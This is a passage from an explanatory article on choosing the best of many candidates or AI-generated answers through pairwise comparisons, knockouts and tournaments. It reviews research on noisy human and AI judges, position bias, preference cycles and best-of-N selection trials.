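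Falahatgar, Hao and colleagues (2017) later showed that strong transitivity is enough without the triangle inequality. But even strong transitivity is unrealistic when candidates resemble each other. Suppose voters are spread evenly along a line and prefer the nearer of two proposals, and there are proposals at the median, the 90th percentile and the 91st. A random voter prefers the median to the 90th-percentile proposal 70% of the time, and the 90th-percentile proposal to the 91st 90.5% of the time. The median beats the 91st only 70.5% of the time, but strong transitivity would require at least 90.5%. Sampled answers can break the condition in the same way. If B is a copy of C with one obvious error removed, nearly every voter will prefer B to C, while a different answer A may beat both by a small margin.

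Both examples satisfy medium transitivity. *The Limits of Maxing, Ranking, and Preference Learning* (Falahatgar, Jain and colleagues, 2018) gives a method for that condition whose number of comparisons still grows only linearly with n. It also proves that under weak transitivity the number must grow with n². A candidate may then be nearly tied with almost everyone but lose heavily to a single rival, and finding that rival can require comparing the candidate with all the others.

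### When only a Condorcet winner exists

Preferences may also be partly cyclic, with a Condorcet winner at the top but no consistent order among the other candidates. *The Sampling Complexity of Condorcet Winner Identification in Dueling Bandits* (Saad, Thuot and Verzelen, 2026) assumes only that a Condorcet winner exists. A duel is one noisy comparison, and the gap Δ between two candidates is the probability that the first beats the second, minus one half. The noise can come from a judge's errors or from asking a different person each time.

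To tell a gap of Δ from a tie takes on the order of 1/Δ² duels, because the error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of observations. Checking that the winner beats each rival i, with total risk δ, therefore takes on the order of

log(1/δ) × Σ 1/Δᵢ²

duels, where Δᵢ is the winner's gap over rival i. Saad and colleagues credit this bound to Maiti and colleagues (2024). With 1,000 candidates, gaps of 0.1 and 95% confidence, the sum has 999 terms of 100 each, and log(1/δ) is about 3. This gives roughly 300,000 duels, before constants and smaller logarithmic factors.

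The formula also shows that an approximate winner is the only practical target when proposals lie on a line. With 10,000 evenly spaced proposals, the median beats its nearest rivals by tiny margins, so finding the exact winner takes almost 4 billion duels between randomly chosen voters. Having all 10,000 residents vote in every match of a knockout would take only 100 million votes.

The organiser can sometimes rule out a candidate with fewer duels by comparing it with another losing candidate instead of the Condorcet winner, since a clear defeat by anyone is enough. In the example on the line, the proposal at the 91st percentile loses to the median with a gap of 0.205, but to its neighbour at the 90th with a gap of 0.405. The second defeat takes about a quarter as many duels to confirm.

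Comparisons between the winner's rivals don't help identify the winner under strong transitivity, because each rival then loses most heavily to the winner. They help most when the winner beats its rivals narrowly and the rivals beat each other by large margins.

But the organiser doesn't know in advance who beats whom. Saad and colleagues divide the duels needed to rule out a candidate into exploration, to find an opponent that beats it, and certification, to confirm the defeat. If s of the K candidates beat it with a gap of at least Δ, exploration takes on the order of K/(sΔ²) duels and certification takes on the order of log(1/δ)/Δ².

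Suppose that, of 1,000 candidates, one beats a given loser with a gap of 0.3 and 100 beat it with a gap of 0.1. Finding the single strong opponent takes about 11,000 duels, and confirming the defeat takes another 33. Finding one of the 100 weaker opponents takes about 1,000 duels and confirming that defeat takes another 300, so the weaker opponent is the better choice here. If the organiser wants much more certainty, confirming a defeat takes more duels, and searching longer for a strong opponent becomes worthwhile.

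Ruling out the winner's rivals can take far fewer duels than checking the winner's matches. Suppose the winner beats each of its 999 rivals only 51% of the time, but each rival loses to each of 100 other candidates 80% of the time. Checking the winner's matches takes about 30 million duels, while ruling out the rivals takes about 111,000 for exploration and 33,000 for certification. If each rival lost that clearly to only one other candidate, exploration alone would take about 11 million.

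The method that Saad and colleagues propose doesn't need to know which case applies. In each round, it divides the votes for every remaining candidate between two tasks:

- Half go towards finding a strong opponent among all the original candidates and measuring the gap.
- The other half estimate how the candidate does in its worse matches against the remaining candidates.

The algorithm then drops the lowest-scoring eighth. If the final evidence isn't strong enough, it starts again with twice the budget. Saad and colleagues prove lower bounds that match the number of duels it needs up to logarithmic factors, so the trade-off between exploration and certification is unavoidable. In simulations with 100 to 900 candidates, in which each loser was tied with about 70% of the other losers, the algorithm's number of duels grew more slowly than that of two earlier methods. Saad and colleagues gave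 each method a fixed factor to offset its overcautious theoretical constants.

### Random errors in triads

When opinions lie on a line, the organiser wants a candidate near the median, and errors do surprisingly little harm. If each vote in a triad is wrong with probability q, the middle member wins with probability (1 − q)², one of the two outer members wins with probability q, and otherwise all three tie. The two outer members have equal chances if the middle member is equally likely to vote for either of them.

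Goel and Lee didn't work out how such errors affect the final winner, so the following figures come from a new, unpublished and approximate calculation. It assumes that ties leave the urn unchanged. As in the original proof, the line is cut in two, and the balls on one side are coloured red and the rest blue. If a draw contains two red balls and one blue, the blue ball turns red when either red ball wins, which has probability (1 − q)² + q/2. Both red balls turn blue when the blue ball wins, which has probability q/2.

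The majority colour therefore gains m = (1 − q)² − q/2 balls on average, and the mean square of the change is s = (1 − q)² + 5q/2. Without errors, both are 1. Under a diffusion approximation, which treats many small random steps as continuous motion, errors multiply the variance of the winner's rank by s/m. At q = 0.2, m is 0.54 and s is 1.14, so the standard deviation grows by a factor of about 1.45.

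| Error rate | Middle member wins a triad | Spread of the winner among 10,000 (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 50 places |
| 10% | 81% | at most about 59 |
| 20% | 64% | at most about 73 |
| 30% | 49% | at most about 95 |
| 40% | 36% | at most about 146 |

These are upper estimates because a name that appears twice in a draw wins without a vote, which leaves no chance of error. Such draws become common as fewer names remain. At an error rate of 20%, about 95% of winners would still fall within 143 places of the median, and such a winner would get at least 48.5% of an error-free vote against any rival.

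Errors also slow the process down. A central participant's number of balls grows at only 0.54 times its usual rate when q is 0.2, so the rough estimate of 18 comparisons per person rises to at most about 34. Both estimates assume that every vote has the same error rate, but people would probably make more mistakes when two proposals are almost equally far from their own. Such mistakes would be most common in the late rounds, when the remaining proposals are close together and a wrong winner does little harm.

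Triads work less well when everyone votes for quality and the goal is to find the single best answer. With 80% accuracy, a ball that belongs to the best answer becomes three balls with probability 0.64, remains one ball after a tie with probability 0.16 and disappears with probability 0.2. If x is the probability that all its descendants eventually disappear, then x = 0.64x³ + 0.16x + 0.2, which gives x = 0.25. The best of 10,000 answers would therefore win about 75% of the time, after roughly 85,000 comparisons. A knockout in which the required lead starts at three votes and rises would find the best answer 98% of the time with about 66,000 comparisons.

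### Total comparisons for 10,000 candidates

The table gives totals, not averages per rater. "20% errors" means that each vote independently has a 20% chance of being wrong.

| Target | Method | Conditions | Total comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1%, 95% of the time | Knockout among 299 random candidates | No errors | 298 |
| Top 1%, 94% of the time | Knockout among 1,024, three votes per match | 20% errors | 3,069 |
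| The best | Knockout | No errors, transitive preferences | 9,999 |
| The best, 77% of the time | Knockout, nine votes per match | 20% errors | 89,991 |
| The best, 98% of the time | Knockout, required lead rising from three | 20% errors | about 66,000 |
| Condorcet winner, or proof that none exists | Knockout, then the winner's remaining matches | No errors | 19,985 |
| Condorcet winner, 95% of the time | Duels with the winner | Gaps of 0.1, a winner exists | about 3 million, before constants |
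| Within 100 places of the median, 95% of the time | Triads | Line, no errors | perhaps 150,000 to 200,000 |
| Within 143 places of the median, 95% of the time | Triads, ties ignored | Line, 20% errors | at most about 340,000 |

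## How accurate and consistent human and AI judges are

The vote totals for noisy judges are based on the assumption that a judge picks the better answer 80% of the time and that its errors vary from vote to vote. Recent AI judges come close to 80% when two answers clearly differ, but they do much worse on close pairs. Asking the same model again corrects few of its mistakes.

### How often people agree with each other

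Most tests of AI judges treat human preferences as the right answers, although people often disagree. *ELSPR* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) cites 65.7% agreement among human annotators on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of instructions with pairs of model answers.

Individual annotators may be more accurate than that. Suppose every pair has a right answer and each annotator finds it with probability a, independently of the others. Two annotators agree if both are right or both are wrong, which has probability

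a² + (1 − a)².

Two annotators who are each right 80% of the time, independently, would agree on 68% of pairs, so 65.7% agreement corresponds to an accuracy of about 78%. This calculation counts every disagreement as a mistake, but there is no single right choice when annotators want different things from an answer. On the same benchmark, the language model Qwen2.5-Max matched the majority of three annotators 68.9% of the time, so it judged these pairs roughly as well as a person.

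Experts can disagree even more. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models can choose between proposals for AI safety research. Ten researchers in the field first scored proposals written by a language model. Their initial preferences matched their colleagues' only 53% of the time, barely above chance. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. When a researcher was strongly confident in a revised judgment, colleagues outside the discussion agreed with it 68% of the time.

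The final benchmark has 92 pairs, each labeled by one confident researcher who had scored the two proposals at least two points apart on a five-point scale. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would agree with these labels 77% of the time. Part of the improvement comes from leaving out close pairs, but a knockout tournament can't leave them out.

The best AI model, Claude Fable 5, matched 60% of the labels, but only at its highest reasoning effort. At low effort it matched 48%. With 92 pairs, the score from random guessing has a standard deviation of about five percentage points, so 60% is only narrowly better than chance. None of the other models was clearly better than chance.

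A reader of the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that neither the researchers nor the models had enough time to form a considered opinion, because the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal and the models wrote little and couldn't search the web.

### Why a good correlation can hide poor choices

Best-of-N selection requires a judge that can tell apart answers to the same prompt. Developers often check a judge by correlating its scores with reference scores across many prompts, but this correlation can be misleading. For example, a judge might give 90 points to every answer to an easy question and 40 to every answer to a hard one. If the answers to the easy question are better, the correlation is high, but the judge can't choose between two answers to the same question.

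*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) measured the size of this problem on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. Each prompt had four answers from Llama models, and GPT-5 scored each answer from 0 to 100. The scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores. Subtracting each prompt's average, which leaves only the differences between answers to the same prompt, lowered the correlation to 0.27.

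Landesberg measures the effect on selection with recovery, the share of the possible gain over a random choice that the judge achieves. In one of his examples, four answers have qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. A random choice averages 0.74 and a perfect one gets 0.90, so a judge with 21% recovery would average about 0.78. GPT-5's recovery was 21.0%. It chose the best of four answers for 31.6% of the prompts, compared with about 25% for a random choice.

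Many of the failures were ties. GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores, and 67% of pairs of answers to the same prompt received equal scores. When the top answers tie, the system has to choose among them at random.

Other judges scored a sample of 500 prompts, with very different results:

| Judge | Overall correlation | Correlation within a prompt | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
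| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

GPT-5.2 captured more than three times as much of the possible gain as GPT-5 did on the full set, so the 21% doesn't show what newer judges can do. The reference scores came from an earlier evaluation, and Landesberg treats them as an imperfect measure of quality.

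The choice of candidates matters as much as the choice of judge. When Landesberg added a deliberately unhelpful answer to each prompt, GPT-5's recovery rose from 21% to 67%, although GPT-5 was no better at telling the other four answers apart. Samples from a single model may be especially hard to tell apart. In a pilot with 24 prompts and four Llama 3.3 70B samples per prompt, GPT-4.1-mini captured only 2.2% of the possible gain. The pilot is too small to give a reliable figure, but it is the closest of these tests to ordinary best-of-N selection.

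### Asking for a direct comparison

A judge that gives two answers the same score may still be able to tell which is better. Landesberg tested this by showing GPT-5 both answers at once for 7,000 pairs. Ties fell from 59.8% to 3.9%, and recovery rose from 21.1% to 61.2%. The pairs included 500 with a deliberately bad answer, which raised both recovery figures. But direct comparison also helped with the difficult pairs. Where the separate scores had tied and the reference scores differed, GPT-5 usually chose one answer, and 78.5% of these choices were right.

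GPT-5's accuracy in direct comparisons was 80.6%, counting an unresolved tie as half right, which is almost exactly the rate assumed for the knockout tournaments. Its accuracy ranged from 66.3% when the two answers were closest in quality to 94.1% when they were furthest apart. Strong answers tend to meet each other late in a knockout, so the judge will err more often in the late rounds. Those rounds have the fewest matches, so extra votes per match add least to the total number of votes there.

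Direct comparison doesn't always help with more than two answers. For 3,741 of the four-answer prompts, Landesberg ranked the answers by their wins in the available comparisons, which raised recovery from 20.7% to 51.3%. Hardly any of these prompts had all six comparisons. In a smaller test that did collect all six, separate scores worked better:

- GPT-5 captured 79.8% of the possible gain with separate scores and 68.6% with comparisons, on 40 prompts.
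- GPT-4.1-mini captured 26.2% with separate scores and 12.3% with comparisons, on 100 prompts.

GPT-5's 79.8% is so far above its 21% on the main benchmark that the two tests can't be measuring quite the same thing. An organiser would have to try both methods on answers like those they need to choose from.

### The order of the answers

Position bias is a judge's tendency to prefer an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. It affects recent models too. On TASTE, swapping the order of two proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points, and the models whose probabilities changed most were usually the least accurate.

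The usual remedy for position bias is to ask about each pair in both orders and average the results. Suppose a judge would prefer A to B 60% of the time, but is 20 percentage points more likely to pick an answer when it comes first and 20 points less likely when it comes second. It picks A 80% of the time when A is first and 40% when A is second, which averages to 60%. If the judge always picks the first answer, averaging still removes the bias, but the result is always 50% and gives no information about quality. Swapping also doubles the number of calls, so 100,000 calls cover only 50,000 comparisons.

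*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) found that when the order of two responses was swapped, a small model, Qwen 3 4B, kept the same preference 83% of the time if it answered immediately and 91% if it reasoned first.

### How often a judge's preferences form a cycle

If a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, none of the three is a Condorcet winner. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) looked for such cycles in AlpacaEval in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*. They took three models' answers to the same instruction and had a judge compare each pair twice in each order. They averaged the four results for each pair and counted the instructions on which the three averages contradicted each other.

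With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, this happened on 4.0% of instructions when the three models differed clearly in ability and on 8.5% when all three were similar. With the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo, the rate was between 20.9% and 22.9% whether or not the models were similar. Both judges are now several generations old.

A short calculation puts these rates in perspective. Suppose the three answers have a true order and the judge gets each pair wrong with probability e, independently. A cycle arises if the judge reverses only the best and worst answers, or if it gets that pair right and both of the others wrong. The probability is

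e(1 − e)² + e²(1 − e) = e(1 − e).

A judge that chooses at random for each pair therefore produces cycles 25% of the time, and GPT-3.5-Turbo's rate was close to that. Position bias explains much of its result, since changing the order of the answers reversed at least one of the three preferences on more than 96% of instructions.

GPT-4-Turbo's cycle rates correspond to random errors on 4% to 9% of pairs. This doesn't show that it is more than 90% accurate, because a consistent bias can lower accuracy without causing cycles. For example, a judge that always prefers the longer answer never produces a cycle, even if many of its choices are wrong.

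Showing each pair in both orders, rather than once in a random order, reduced cycles by 17% to 44% for GPT-4-Turbo, the stronger judge, but made them slightly more common for GPT-3.5-Turbo. GPT-4-Turbo still produced some cycles in which all three preferences stayed the same when the order was swapped, so position bias wasn't the only cause. Xu and colleagues also tried different prompts. A checklist reduced cycles slightly, but allowing ties made them more common, as did asking the judge to reason first, even though this reduced position bias.

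Cycles between individual answers can disappear when researchers average over many instructions. Xu and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo compare 20 models across the whole benchmark and found no cycles in the overall results. Such averaging can help someone ranking models, but an organiser choosing one answer to one prompt can't average over other prompts.

### Removing cycles from a judge's training data

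Developers often train a small judge on the verdicts of a larger one, so the small judge may learn the larger one's inconsistencies. Yu and colleagues tried to prevent this by treating the verdicts as a tournament graph, in which each answer is a point and an arrow leads from the loser of each comparison to the winner. If the verdict changed when the answers swapped places, they recorded a tie, with arrows in both directions. Their method then works as follows:

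1. Find each group of answers in which the arrows lead from every member to every other member, directly or through others. Any cycle lies within such a group.
2. Rank the members of each group by their number of wins, and treat equal numbers as ties.
3. Discard every verdict that contradicts this ranking.

Filtering left about 80% of the verdicts. Yu and colleagues trained one copy of a small Qwen2.5 model on these and another on the full set. On average, 64.3% of answers belonged to cyclic groups for the model trained on the full set, compared with 50.5% for the one trained on the filtered set. Discarding a random fifth of the verdicts had little effect, so the improvement didn't come simply from using less data.

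These percentages are much higher than Xu and colleagues' rates because they measure something else. Each of Yu and colleagues' test questions had seven answers, which form 35 sets of three. If 4% to 8.5% of those sets contain a cycle, an average question has between one and three cycles, and a single cycle can draw several other answers into its group. Ties also add to the total, since A, B and C all count as cyclic if A ties with B, B ties with C, and A beats C. A question may still have a Condorcet winner if the cycles involve only the weaker answers.

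The filtered data made the small judge more consistent but hardly more accurate. Its agreement with human annotators rose from 66.5% to 67.1%. The filter removes contradictions by ranking answers by their wins, but it keeps the larger judge's mistakes if that judge consistently prefers the wrong kind of answer.

### Do more votes correct the errors?

Jayarao and colleagues' experiments suggest how often a model repeats its own mistakes. They tested Qwen 3 4B on RewardBench, a set of answer pairs with known preferences, and combined repeated judgments using three times the compute of a single one. The last column of the table shows the expected accuracy of a majority of three votes, a²(3 − 2a), assuming independent errors and the same accuracy a on every pair.

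| Type of question | One judgment | Repeated judgments, measured | Three independent votes, calculated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 95.1% | 96.1% | 99.3% |
| Difficult chat | 60.1% | 61.7% | 64.9% |
| Safety | 84.2% | 84.5% | 93.3% |
| Reasoning | 77.1% | 77.8% | 86.6% |

The judge achieved 3% to 34% of the improvement that independent votes would have brought. We would expect this if it gets most pairs either right every time or wrong every time. Most of the votes in the previous section's nine-vote matches would then be wasted.

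Landesberg got a similar result with repeated scores. Scoring each answer five times raised accuracy on 500 prompts only from 48.4% to 51.4%, mostly by breaking ties. Rescoring only the top two answers when their scores were close raised accuracy to 51.0% with 7.7 calls per prompt instead of 20.

Letting the judge think for longer can be a better use of the same computation. Turning on reasoning raised Qwen 3 4B's accuracy from 77% to 96% on reasoning questions and from 60% to 79% on difficult chat, using about twice as much computation as an immediate answer. But when Landesberg asked a judge to think step by step before scoring, its accuracy on 300 Chatbot Arena prompts fell from 39% to 35%. Reasoning may help most when the judge can check an answer, as it can with a calculation, and less when the choice is a matter of taste.

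Different models can also share errors. Suppose three judges are each right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, their majority is right 90% of the time. If all three get the same 10% of pairs wrong and their other errors are independent, the majority is right only 87% of the time. Adding more judges that also get those pairs wrong cannot raise accuracy above 90%.

TASTE provides an example of such a shared error. The researchers and the models had the same instructions not to put much weight on how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it, but the models still gave this too much weight. On the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question, hiding the question improved the models' accuracy by 17 percentage points. A panel of these models would have repeated the mistake. The organiser corrected it by changing the prompt, which required no extra votes.

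Judges trained on the same teacher's verdicts are also a poor choice for an independent panel. In Yu and colleagues' experiment, 64% of answers were in cyclic groups when judged by a small model trained on unfiltered verdicts from Qwen2.5-Max, compared with 68% when judged by Qwen2.5-Max itself. The small model had learned to imitate its teacher, so the two may make the same errors, although the similar percentages don't prove this.

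### Does one number describe an answer?

A scalar reward model scores each answer separately and ranks them by score, so its rankings can't form a cycle. A general preference model takes both answers as input and directly estimates which one people would prefer, which allows for cycles. If preferences fit a single scale, a scalar model can represent them just as well.

Xu and colleagues' results allow a rough test. They used the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that A beats B depends only on the difference between their scores:

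P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + e^(−(score of A − score of B))).

GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o tied with each other, so on a single scale they should have equal scores and do equally well against any third model. Against Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o won 68% of the time and GPT-4-Turbo won 72%. A single scale describes these averages fairly well, but not exactly.

A scalar model can fit the votes perfectly even when raters disagree. Suppose half of them always prefer a brief answer and the other half a detailed one. Each answer gets 50% of the votes, so the model gives both the same score, although no rater considers them equally good.

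On a scale of quality, every rater wants the answer at the top and disagreements are mistakes, whereas on a scale of length, one rater may want 100 words and another 500. Both sets of preferences are single-peaked, but Goel and Lee's proof that triads find the middle applies only to scales like length.

A lack of cycles doesn't prove that opinions fit either kind of scale. In the town's vote, Anna ranks the park first and the pool last, and the three residents' preferences form a cycle. If two more residents vote as Anna does, the cycle disappears. The park beats the library by four votes to one and the pool by three to two, and the library beats the pool by four to one. But each option is still somebody's last choice, which is impossible when opinions lie on a line. So the scarcity of cycles in the Finnish consultation and the Yahoo ratings is only weak evidence for a one-dimensional model.

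The researchers' discussions for TASTE give some idea of why people disagree. Baig and colleagues used a language model to sort the disagreements by cause:

- 23% came from different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would generalise.
- 21% came from giving different weights to importance, tractability and novelty.
- 17% came from one researcher misreading the proposal.
- 9% came from one researcher not knowing about earlier work.

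The rest had other causes, including confusing text. Careful reading could remove the misunderstandings, but the differences in weights would remain, and with three criteria they are enough to cause a cycle. Suppose three proposals have these scores:

| Proposal | Importance | Tractability | Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 3 |

If three raters each care about only one criterion, and each about a different one, A beats C, C beats B and B beats A, each by two votes to one. A single judge that prefers whichever proposal is ahead on more criteria produces the same cycle, even if it makes no random errors.

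Majority preferences can't form a cycle when an odd number of raters score proposals by a weighted sum of only two criteria. If we order the raters by the weight they give the first criterion, the preference between any two proposals changes at most once along the line. The majority therefore always agrees with the median rater, whose ranking has no cycle.

An organiser could test whether raters' preferences fit on a line by showing many raters the same three answers and asking which is the worst. If the answers differ mainly in quality, nearly everyone will name the same one. If raters have different ideal points on a line, they will split their votes between the two outer answers, and none will name the middle one. If all three answers get a substantial share of the votes, the organiser should ask the same raters again to check for random mistakes. If their choices stay the same, no single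 line fits their preferences.

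## Trials of pairwise selection among sampled answers

Most published trials of pairwise selection choose among eight or sixteen sampled answers, usually with a knockout. In *Aligning Large Language Models by On-Policy Self-Judgment* (2024), the model that generates the answers also judges the knockout. *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (Guan and Du, 2026) describes another early system, PairJudge, in which a model trained to compare pairs of answers judges knockouts among maths solutions. *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) describes a judge that runs a knockout to find the best answer, or compares all pairs if every answer needs a rating. The judge can vote several times on each match.

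Knockouts can also produce grades. In *Knockout LLM Assessment* (Sandan, Dinh and Niehues, 2025), three Llama models scored both answers in every match, and each answer's grade was its average score over its matches. These grades had an average correlation of 0.475 with expert grades, compared with 0.405 when the models scored each answer separately. But when the largest model, Llama 3.1 70B, judged translations, the knockout lowered the correlation from 0.397 to 0.268. Answers that survived the first round got more accurate grades than the others on university exams, but less accurate ones on translation. Sandan and colleagues suggest that a capable judge can grade a simple task well without a comparison, so seeing a second answer only adds noise.

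### Five judges with one criterion each

Guan and Du gave each judge a narrower question. Their system samples eight answers and runs a knockout in which five AI judges vote on every match. On maths problems, two judges assess general correctness, and the other three assess units, domain knowledge and edge cases. Each judge sees the pair in both orders, and if its two verdicts differ, the system assigns its vote at random. The seven matches therefore take 70 judge calls.

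The answers came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.2 and the small model Qwen3-8B. The judges were cheaper models, Gemini 2.5 Flash for Gemini's answers and GPT-5-mini for the other two. There were five tasks:

- 150 problems from AIME, an American school mathematics competition
- 93 problems from HMMT, a harder competition run by students at Harvard and MIT
- 300 multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions
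- 300 chess games in which the model must complete a legal move
- 300 chess positions in which it must find the best move

The system had the best result in 14 of the 15 combinations of model and task. The exception was Gemini 3.1 Pro on legal chess moves, where majority voting got one more problem right. The table shows GPT-5.2's results on the four tasks that have right and wrong answers.

| Selection method | Judge calls | AIME | HMMT | Humanity's Last Exam | Legal chess moves |
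|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | 0 | 66.0% | 26.9% | 12.0% | 52.7% |
| Five criteria, each answer judged separately | 40 | 78.0% | 36.6% | 12.7% | 62.0% |
| Knockout, one general judge, five votes per match | 70 | 69.3% | 31.2% | 11.0% | 61.7% |
| Knockout, five criteria | 70 | 82.7% | 39.8% | 15.0% | 70.0% |

The second and third rows show how much each part of the method contributes. In the second, the five judges approve or reject each answer separately, and the answer with the most approvals wins. In the third, one judge says which answer is better overall, five times per match. Judging answers separately did better than these general comparisons in nine of the ten combinations Guan and Du tested with Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2, and the general comparisons beat majority voting in only four. So a knockout isn't an improvement in itself, and most of the benefit here depends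 on what the judges look for.

Giving the general judge five votes per match instead of one raised GPT-5.2's AIME score only from 66.7% to 69.3%, which fits the earlier evidence that a model tends to repeat its own mistakes. Five judges that look for different faults make more varied errors, even when all five are the same model.

The judges don't have to be stronger than the model that writes the answers. GPT-5-mini scored 64.7% on AIME when it judged its own samples by the five criteria, compared with 53.3% for majority voting.

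Written criteria also let the organiser change what counts as a good answer. Guan and Du added a sixth judge that preferred short solutions and gave its vote triple weight. The chosen AIME solutions became 13% shorter for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 16% shorter for GPT-5.2. In each of their tests of this kind on the two competitions, accuracy fell by at most three problems.

Each judge reads two solutions at a time, in both orders, so the method can use up to about four times as much input text as separate approvals. It also takes longer, because each round has to wait for the previous one to finish.

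### Why the bracket mattered little

Guan and Du tested the effect of the draw by reshuffling the knockout bracket five times. GPT-5.2's AIME score stayed between 80.7% and 84.0%, always above the 78.0% for separate approvals.

If the judges always prefer a correct answer to an incorrect one, only another correct answer can eliminate a correct one, so a correct answer wins a knockout tournament whatever the draw. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (2026) proves that the same assumption is enough in a tournament of all pairs. With B incorrect answers, every correct answer wins at least B matches, while an incorrect answer can beat only the other incorrect ones and so wins at most B − 1. The proof holds however the judge chooses between two correct answers or two incorrect ones.

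The real judges came fairly close to this. When a correct answer met an incorrect one, the majority of the five judges preferred the correct answer in 78% to 92% of matches, depending on the model and task. For GPT-5.2's chess moves, the figure was 87.9%. If every match between a correct and an incorrect answer had this accuracy, independently of the others, a knockout among eight would return a correct answer with these probabilities:

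- 68% if one of the eight is correct
- 87% if two are correct
- 97% if four are correct

An unlucky loss or a bad draw for one correct answer hardly matters when there are several, but a lone correct answer has to win three matches in a row.

The individual judges were also consistent, with transitive preferences on 89% to 98% of triples of answers, compared with the 75% expected from random choices. But Guan and Du measured this for each judge separately, and a majority vote among five consistent judges can still produce a cycle if the judges use different criteria.

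They also tried other types of tournament. In a double elimination, an answer drops out after two losses. In a Swiss tournament, nobody drops out, and each round pairs answers with similar records. The results for GPT-5.2 on legal chess moves were:

| Tournament | Matches | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Knockout | 7 | 70.0% |
| Swiss | 12 | 70.3% |
| Double elimination | 14 or 15 | 72.3% |
| All pairs | 28 | 75.7% |
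| Perfect choice among the eight | none | 80.0% |

All four are far above majority voting, which scored 52.7%. Extra matches still helped. The knockout missed an available correct answer on 30 of the 300 problems, and comparing all pairs reduced this to 13. Comparing all pairs took four times as many matches, which is practical for eight answers but not for thousands.

### One model that writes and judges

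*V1* (Singh, Li and colleagues, 2026) looks for a compromise between a knockout tournament and comparing every pair. The same model writes all the answers and compares them, so self-preference is less of a concern, but the model may still find its own mistakes convincing.

In each comparison, the model rates both answers from 1 to 10, and the result counts more when the ratings are further apart. Suppose an answer wins one comparison 9 to 3 and loses another 6 to 7. Its ordinary win rate would be 50%, but the win has a weight of 6/9 and the loss a weight of 1/9, so its weighted win rate is 6/7, or 86%. A small minimum weight ensures that ties still count.

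The system chooses the matches in two phases:

1. The coverage phase makes sure that every answer gets a minimum number of comparisons. It starts with random pairs, then matches answers that have had too few comparisons with others that have similar win rates so far.
2. The Swiss phase spends the remaining comparisons on close contests. It sorts the answers by win rate and pairs near neighbours, preferring pairs that haven't met.

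Singh and colleagues allowed one, two or three times as many comparisons as there were answers. With 16 answers, that is 16, 32 or 48 comparisons, while comparing all pairs would take 120. Since each comparison involves two answers, each answer takes part in two, four or six comparisons on average.

In the baseline, the same model scored each answer separately on the same scale. With 16 answers, pairwise selection raised accuracy on CodeContests, a set of programming problems, from 66.1% to 73.3% for GPT-OSS-20B and from 39.4% to 46.1% for the smaller Qwen3-4B-Instruct. On LiveCodeBench v5, another set of programming problems, the gains were 8.6 and 4.3 percentage points, respectively.

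Pairwise selection also did better for the same amount of computation. With 64 model calls, enough for 16 answers and 48 comparisons, Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved about 45% of the programming problems on average, compared with about 33% using separate scores.

In one test, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote eight patches for each of 300 real software bugs and then chose one without running any code. It chose a working patch for 33.3% of the bugs when it compared patches in pairs and for 28.3% when it scored each patch separately. Taking the first patch worked for 26.3%.

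Separate scoring often failed because too many answers got full marks. On one programming problem, Qwen3-4B-Instruct gave 12 of its 16 solutions 10 out of 10 and then picked one that was too slow. Pairwise comparisons revealed the difference in speed. On another problem, the only correct solution of the 16 scored 8 and a wrong one scored 10, but the correct one came first in the pairwise comparisons.

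Comparing answers at all helped more than choosing the pairs carefully. On LiveCodeBench v6, with 48 comparisons, GPT-OSS-20B scored 76.3% with the two-phase method and 72.5% with random pairs, a difference of five problems out of 131.

### Choosing among 8, 16 and 256 proofs

Majority voting can't choose between proofs because they hardly ever match word for word. *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues, 2025) compared tournaments between proofs to scoring each proof separately, using the open-weight models GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-235B as judges.

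One set of trials chose among sampled proofs either by comparing every pair or by scoring each proof 32 times and averaging the scores. Pairwise comparison took 28 judgments per problem with eight proofs and 120 with 16, while scoring took 256 and 512. Which method did better depended on the judge and the set of problems. The tests were too small to detect a modest difference. The set with 16 proofs per problem had only 29 problems, and 15 of them had no correct proof, so selection could make a difference on only 14.

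For hundreds of proofs, both methods become very expensive. All pairs of 256 proofs would take 32,640 comparisons, and scoring each proof 32 times would take 8,192 judgments. Mahdavi and colleagues therefore combined a knockout with separate scoring:

1. Run a knockout until 16 of the 256 proofs are left, which takes 240 comparisons.
2. Score each of the 16 proofs 32 times, which takes 512 judgments.
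3. Return the proof with the highest average score.

The total is 752 calls, most of them for the last 16 proofs. Feige and colleagues' noisy knockout follows the same principle.

The 256-proof version returned a correct proof half the time on one problem from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, which GPT-OSS-120B could only just solve. The baseline without the extra computation never did. A single problem is weak evidence of the average benefit. On maths problems with a final answer, which are easier to mark, the combined method clearly beat majority voting and matched or beat a knockout alone. With GPT-OSS-120B, it solved every AIME 2025 problem in all eight runs.

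### Knockouts among thousands

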